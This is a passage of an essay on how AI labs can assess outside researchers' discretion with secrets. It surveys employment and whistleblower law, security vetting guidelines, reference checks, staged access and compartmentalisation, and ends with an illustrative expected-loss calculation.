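American law distinguishes between reading someone's posts and paying another company to do it. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a report on an applicant's character or reputation must first tell her in writing and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. The copy matters because screeners make mistakes, such as attributing a stranger's posts to an applicant with a similar username. In 2011, Federal Trade Commission staff treated a company that compiled reports from applicants' social media as covered by the Act. But a manager who reads an applicant's posts himself doesn't need permission and doesn't have to tell her what he found.

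In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. The test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson*, which an employment appeal tribunal decided in 2009. Tim Nicholson said that a property company had made him redundant because of his belief in catastrophic man-made climate change, and the tribunal held that the law could protect such a belief if it met five conditions:

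- The person must genuinely hold it.
- It must be a belief, not an opinion based on the present state of information.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It must be sufficiently cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
- It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, and compatible with human dignity and other people's basic rights.

Fear of AI might fail the second condition. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and says she would change it if next year's models behaved better, is describing an opinion based on present information. She would have a stronger claim if she believed that nobody has the right to risk humanity's survival, and had turned down jobs because of that belief. Nicholson's belief passed even though it also rested partly on scientific evidence. No tribunal appears to have ruled on a belief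 about AI risk.

British courts also separate a belief from the way someone expresses it. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal considered a school worker who lost her job over Facebook posts about sex education and gender. It held that an employer may act against the expression of a protected belief only if the expression was objectionable and the response was proportionate. The court found that the school's response was disproportionate.

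### Visitors, contractors and grantees

The researcher who wants to visit the lab may never become its employee, so much of this law might not apply to her. The table shows how far it seems to apply.

| Law | Contractor | Evaluator employed by another organisation | Grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's sections 1101 and 1102 | Text refers only to employees; untested | Protects her from her own employer; untested against the lab | Text refers only to employees; untested |
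| SB 53's whistleblower rules | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act's employment rules | Disputed | Untested | Untested |
| UK Equality Act | Covered if she must do the work personally | Probably covered if her employer supplies her to the lab under a contract; untested for AI evaluators | Doubtful |

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission have read the Fair Credit Reporting Act's employment rules as covering contractors, but several trial courts have disagreed. British law is more generous to contractors. Maya Forstater was a visiting fellow at a think tank that stopped working with her after she tweeted about sex and gender. In 2022 a tribunal found that the think tank had discriminated against her because of her beliefs, both by not offering her a job and by not renewing her fellowship.

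SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't mention embedded evaluators, although their job is to look for the dangers the law addresses. A METR evaluator, like any member of the public, may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a lab could respond by ending her access. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That protects her from a lawsuit over the secret, but not from losing her place at the lab. For visitors, the agreement they sign may therefore matter more than any of these laws.

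### A belief or a breach?

Employers have good reason to want some freedom to refuse people without proof of a breach, because a lab that had to wait for proof could not prevent the first one. A training method loses much of its value once a competitor has it, and no court order can make the competitor forget it.

Courts have long accepted that employers may dismiss people for disloyal acts. A judicial opinion in vLex's *Wise v. Southern Pacific* calls disloyalty to an employer "a private treason" and quotes the US Supreme Court's view that there is "no more elemental cause" for dismissal. The Supreme Court case, from 1953, was about television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes. The technicians had acted to harm their employer, which is different from holding an opinion that worries a manager.

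California employers may also fire an employee whose political activities significantly disrupt the business or her own duties, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*. So a lab could discipline someone who missed a week of work to protest outside a rival's offices, as long as it would also discipline someone who missed a week to go skiing.

The clearest lawful reason to reject or dismiss someone is a proven breach. If a researcher published a previous employer's unreleased results, the lab can reject her for that, whatever she believes about AI. Rejecting her for signing a petition means acting on her beliefs, which is a legal risk in California. A post saying she would leak a training method to slow the industry down falls between these cases. The lab would say she has announced that she intends to break a contract, while she might say she was arguing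 for a cause. The lab probably has the better argument, but this is also untested.

Cases with mixed motives are harder. Suppose a covered employee warns her manager about a catastrophic risk, and a month later the lab dismisses her for discussing work on an unapproved app. SB 53 lets developers discipline people for unrelated conduct. But according to FindLaw's text of the law, if she shows that her warning probably contributed to the dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. It could do so by showing that it had dismissed other people for using the same app. That would be more difficult if her file contained old posts of hers marked "likely to leak".

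## What would tell a lab more than a public record does?

A lab that doubts our researcher's discretion can do more than read her posts. It can talk to people who have told her secrets, investigate her background, or tell her a minor secret and see whether she keeps it. It can also arrange her work so that less depends on her discretion.

| Option | What the lab observes | Evidence that it works | Main cost | If she is remote |
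|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | How she treated other people's secrets | Modest for job performance | A few hours | Works by phone |
| Formal vetting | Money, foreign ties, past violations | Thin, even for government clearances | Money and her privacy | Difficult across borders |
| Staged access | How she treats the lab's own small secrets | Direct, but only for that kind of secret | Months of waiting | Works for documents |
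| Limiting what she sees | Nothing about her | Arithmetic and expert judgement | Slower work, weaker reviews | Depends on what she needs |

### Asking people who have confided in her

John Wentworth asked how anybody can show that they have kept secrets, if part of keeping one is hiding that it exists. The researcher can't, but the people who confided in her sometimes can, once the secret is out. If a co-author sent her a draft in 2022 and published it eight months later, he can tell the lab that she had the draft all that time and that he never heard of it getting out. This works better for unpublished results than for infohazards, because nobody can vouch for her keeping a secret whose existence must stay hidden.

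The co-author's knowledge has a gap, because he knows only that no leak got back to him. If she told one friend who kept quiet, he will still praise her. Questions about particular events narrow the gap a little. Before he accepts a secret, Raemon likes to ask people whether they can keep one, how they know, and what they mean by the word. A lab could put more detailed versions to a referee:

- Roughly what sort of thing did you tell her, and how long did it have to stay private?
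- Did she ask about the terms, or did you have to explain them?
- Who else knew, and did any of it come out?
- Has she ever let something slip? Did you hear about it from her?
- Has she ever stopped you from telling her something?
- What would you still not tell her?

A comment under Raemon's post suggested the question about stopping people. Its writer had interrupted a member of their sports club who was describing patients, and warned that it is easier than most people think to identify someone from such details. Published posts seldom show that kind of tact. Another commenter asks people whether they are private or public by default, which a lab could ask both the researcher and her referees to see if the answers match. (A referee who answers the first question in great detail has told the lab something about himself.)

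In their 1998 review of selection methods, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported a correlation of 0.26 between reference checks and job performance. At that correlation, a lab using references to choose between two candidates would pick the better one about 58 per cent of the time. References could be better or worse at predicting whether someone will keep secrets than at predicting job performance. Asking every referee the same questions at least makes the answers comparable.

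Candidates also choose referees who like them, so the lab can ask to call someone the researcher did not suggest, such as a former collaborator she has argued with in public. It should get her agreement first, because a surprise call to her current employer could reveal that she is thinking of leaving.

### What American security officials look at

US officials decide whom to trust with secrets by following the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. According to the Department of Energy, SEAD 4 replaced guidelines first issued in 1997. It applies to contractors, consultants and grantees as well as employees, and has 13 headings, including allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information.

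Under its "whole-person concept", officials weigh all the reliable information about someone, past and present, favourable and unfavourable. They consider how serious an incident was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was, why she did it, and whether she is likely to do it again. A manager who finds an indiscreet comment from 2016 could usefully ask the same questions. But one serious problem can be enough for a refusal, and officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A lab that copied this rule about doubt would turn away nearly every stranger, since some doubt always remains.

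SEAD 4 says, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." These include supporting espionage or sabotage and sympathising with people who use illegal means to influence the government. Criticising the government is not among them. By analogy, a lab would ignore our researcher's alarm about AI but take an interest if she had praised somebody for stealing a model's weights. The analogy is loose, because a visitor has to keep a promise to the lab but doesn't owe it allegiance.

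The heading on protected information is closer to what a lab needs, and it covers companies' proprietary information as well as government secrets. Officials look for deliberate or negligent disclosure to friends, journalists or people at a conference. They also look for storage on unapproved equipment, attempts to see material the person doesn't need, and carelessness that continues after a manager has raised it. An incident counts for less if it was an accident that the person reported promptly, or if the person's instructions were unclear. Unclear instructions would matter in the OpenAI cases if the dismissed researchers are right that the rules kept changing.

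Some of SEAD 4 doesn't suit a lab. It treats outside work for any person or organization that analyses or publishes material on "protected technology" as a possible concern. If AI counted as such a technology, most of an AI safety researcher's career would be a possible concern.

EASI Consult (2009) reviewed the research behind four headings in an earlier version of these criteria: allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. The consultants found almost no research on how people with access to secrets behave, so they borrowed from studies of police corruption, cheating students and traffic violations. That research gave some support to weighing a person's foreign attachments against her American ones, but it also suggested that people can have several attachments and move between them without feeling conflict. Because the guidelines list warning signs, they mostly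 left out the qualities of people who are good at protecting information.

EASI Consult also pointed out that some criteria don't need to predict anything. A government can refuse a clearance to someone who has already helped a foreign spy as a matter of policy, regardless of reoffending rates. A lab could likewise exclude anyone who has published a former employer's secrets, without claiming to have measured the risk.

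Later work didn't settle the question. PERSEREC, the defence research centre that published Herbig's study of spies, examined the Critical Pathway Model, the leading account of how a trusted employee becomes malicious, and described it as a descriptive framework rather than a predictive one. An investigator can use the model to make sense of a known spy's history, but can't use it to pick the next spy out of 1,000 employees with money troubles. The centre closed in October 2024, according to OPA's *Personnel Security*.

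### What RAND asks of staff

In a 2024 report on model weights, RAND advised AI companies to give fewer people access to the weights and to set up insider threat programmes, which look for staff who might misuse their access. Early that year, OpenAI had already advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse unusual activity and promote a secure culture, Futurism reported.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights. It has five cumulative levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable adversary. The first adds little that concerns people. The others would affect our researcher as follows:

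| Level | Meant to stop | Some of the measures for people | Could she work remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opportunistic professional hackers | Security training, sharing only with teams that need to know, protected reporting for whistleblowers | Yes |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background screening, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour, a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment | Yes, on the lab's devices |
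| 4 | Leading state agencies | Review of publications and social media, approval of travel, disclosure of relationships | Only from an approved office |
| 5 | A state's highest-priority operations | Government-style clearance, tighter travel limits, possibly living on site | No |

At level 4 the lab would check some of her posts before she published them. Her public record would then be partly the lab's work, so a second lab reading it would learn less about her.

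The levels are based on expert judgement, and each lab decides which level its secrets need. The specialists mostly agreed on the requirements and costs of the higher levels, but disagreed about whether the lost productivity was worth it. Even at level 4, they expected an employee planted by a foreign state to be hard to detect. The main defence is to divide the secrets so that no single person can access them all. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading labs were between levels 2 and 3 on the matching scale for model weights.

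### Starting with something small

A lab can learn how the researcher handles secrets by sharing some with her in stages. It might send her a paper that is due out in six weeks, then results that must stay private for six months, and show her a training method only if both went well. At each stage the lab sees how she treats its information under terms it set, so it doesn't have to infer this from her opinions or her manners on a forum.

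Besides watching for leaks, the lab can see whether she asks what the terms mean, requests files she doesn't need, and reports her own mistakes. Similarly, under SEAD 4, an official can grant a clearance despite a known problem if the person accepts extra monitoring or restricted access.

The test is best at detecting carelessness. In an invented group, one visitor in ten is careless and leaks one small secret in five, while the others leak one in a hundred. If the lab tells each visitor ten small secrets, a careless visitor has an 11 per cent chance of keeping them all, and a careful one has a 90 per cent chance. Only 1.3 per cent of those who keep all ten are careless, down from 10 per cent of the whole group. If the lab notices only half the leaks, about 4 per cent of the visitors who seem to have kept all ten are careless, which is still much lower than 10 per cent.

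The test is useless against someone who is waiting for the training method. A patient deceiver keeps all ten secrets and therefore passes more often than an honest visitor, who occasionally slips. If one visitor in 1,000 is a deceiver, deceivers make up about 1.2 in 1,000 of those who keep all ten secrets. "Jia Tan" passed every stage of the XZ Utils project in this way. Adding stages means the deception takes more time and resources, but the deceiver still gains as much by succeeding.

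Keeping small secrets is also weak evidence of whether a researcher would disclose something on principle. Nobody has a moral reason to leak a paper that will be public in six weeks, so keeping it quiet doesn't show what she would do if she found a failed safety test. The lab would do better to discuss that case with her beforehand and agree on whom she could tell.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among their measures a "canary trap", in which the lab gives each person or group a slightly different version of a document so that a leaked copy reveals its source. The researcher then risks more by leaking, but she can defeat the trap by describing the document in her own words. The trap can also backfire if the altered detail is a training setting, because an evaluator who relies on it may reach the wrong conclusion about the model's safety. Changing only the wording would avoid this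 problem.

### Needing less trust

Conjecture's secrecy policy starts from the assumption that some people will leak. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, and they act independently, the chance that all *n* of them keep it is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. Next to Conjecture's figures for 30 people, the table shows the same calculation for five:

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | All 30 keep it | All 5 keep it |
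|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

If each person is 95 per cent reliable, cutting the circle from 30 people to five protects the secret slightly better than making all 30 people 99 per cent reliable. The lab can make the cut this week, whereas nobody knows how to make 30 people five times less likely to leak. The table assumes that each person leaks or stays silent independently of the others, which is a simplification. If one confusing rule would trip up several people at once, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than the table shows, but when the rule does cause leaks, it causes several.

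The same calculation explains Conjecture's warning about romantic partners. An employee who tells her partner a secret makes all her colleagues depend on someone they may never have met. If all 30 employees told their partners, and each partner was also 95 per cent reliable, the chance of keeping the secret would fall from 21 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Conjecture's policy sorts projects into secret, private and public. Each secret project has a written list of who knows about it and what, if anything, they may tell others. Everyone on the list can object before a new person joins it. Conjecture preferred to make a whole project secret rather than many separate ideas, so that there would be fewer secrets.

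Conjecture also gave employees guidance for awkward moments. If somebody at a social event mentions an idea close to a secret project, the employee may listen but not discuss it, even if the two may never meet again. An employee who lets something slip should tell the project leader and a coordinator before going back to the people who heard it. The company promised to dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its leaders, but to treat mistakes differently so that people would report them quickly.

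Conjecture did not expect applicants to know whether they could keep secrets, since "most people don't have a good counterfactual model of themselves". It thought stress and isolation made leaks more likely, and named two colleagues employees could confide in. The equivalent for a visitor is someone at the lab who can act on a safety concern, and an agreement listing the outside authorities she may go to. RAND's framework puts protected reporting at level 2, alongside basic training, so it counts as ordinary security even for a lab worried only about opportunistic hackers.

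One weakness of the policy is that a single coordinator knew every secret and also decided whether a leak was deliberate. Conjecture designed the rules to prevent accidents, not to stop spies, and published them while still trying them out, so they are evidence of what a cautious company thought sensible but not of how well the rules worked. Limiting who knows a secret also makes problems harder to catch. Five people are less likely than 30 to notice a mistake, and an evaluator who can't see a model's design may miss the danger she is looking for.

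### Assessing the remote researcher

The lab now wants our researcher to spend two weeks reviewing the safety of a new training method, work that it values at $30,000. Her posts show that she understands such methods, and she has posted under one name for ten years, so it is unlikely that somebody invented her identity for this purpose. She slipped in 2019 by repeating a friend's unpublished result in a comment, and apologised when the friend objected. She has also written that she would report a dangerous lab to a regulator, but the lab disregards this because such a report would be a protected disclosure.

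The lab confirms on a video call that she wrote the posts. Two referees say she kept their drafts private for months. When the lab asks, she also puts the lab in touch with the friend from 2019, who has confided in her several times since and never heard any of it repeated. Over the next six months, the lab sends her several unpublished results, and as far as it can tell, none of them leaks.

The table starts from the invented risks above. A careless slip or a disclosure on principle costs the lab $1 million, and theft costs it $50 million. We assume the 2019 comment doubles her risk of a slip, the references halve it, and the small secrets cut it to a third.

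| After this step | Careless slip | Disclosure on principle | Theft for gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | $59,000 |
| Reading her posts | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | $65,000 |
| References | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | $59,000 |
| Small secrets | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | $55,000 |
| Showing her only half the method | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | $10,000 |

She is now a third as likely to slip as the lab first assumed, but the lab's expected loss has hardly changed. Most of that loss comes from theft, and a patient thief could have produced the same posts, references and good behaviour. The last step keeps the estimates about her the same but assumes that theft of half the method would cost the lab $5 million instead of $50 million.

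On these figures, the lab should show her only half the method, on the lab's own devices, because the expected loss of $55,000 from showing her all of it is more than the review is worth. Her review will then cover only that half, and if she publishes it, she should be free to tell readers that the lab withheld the rest.
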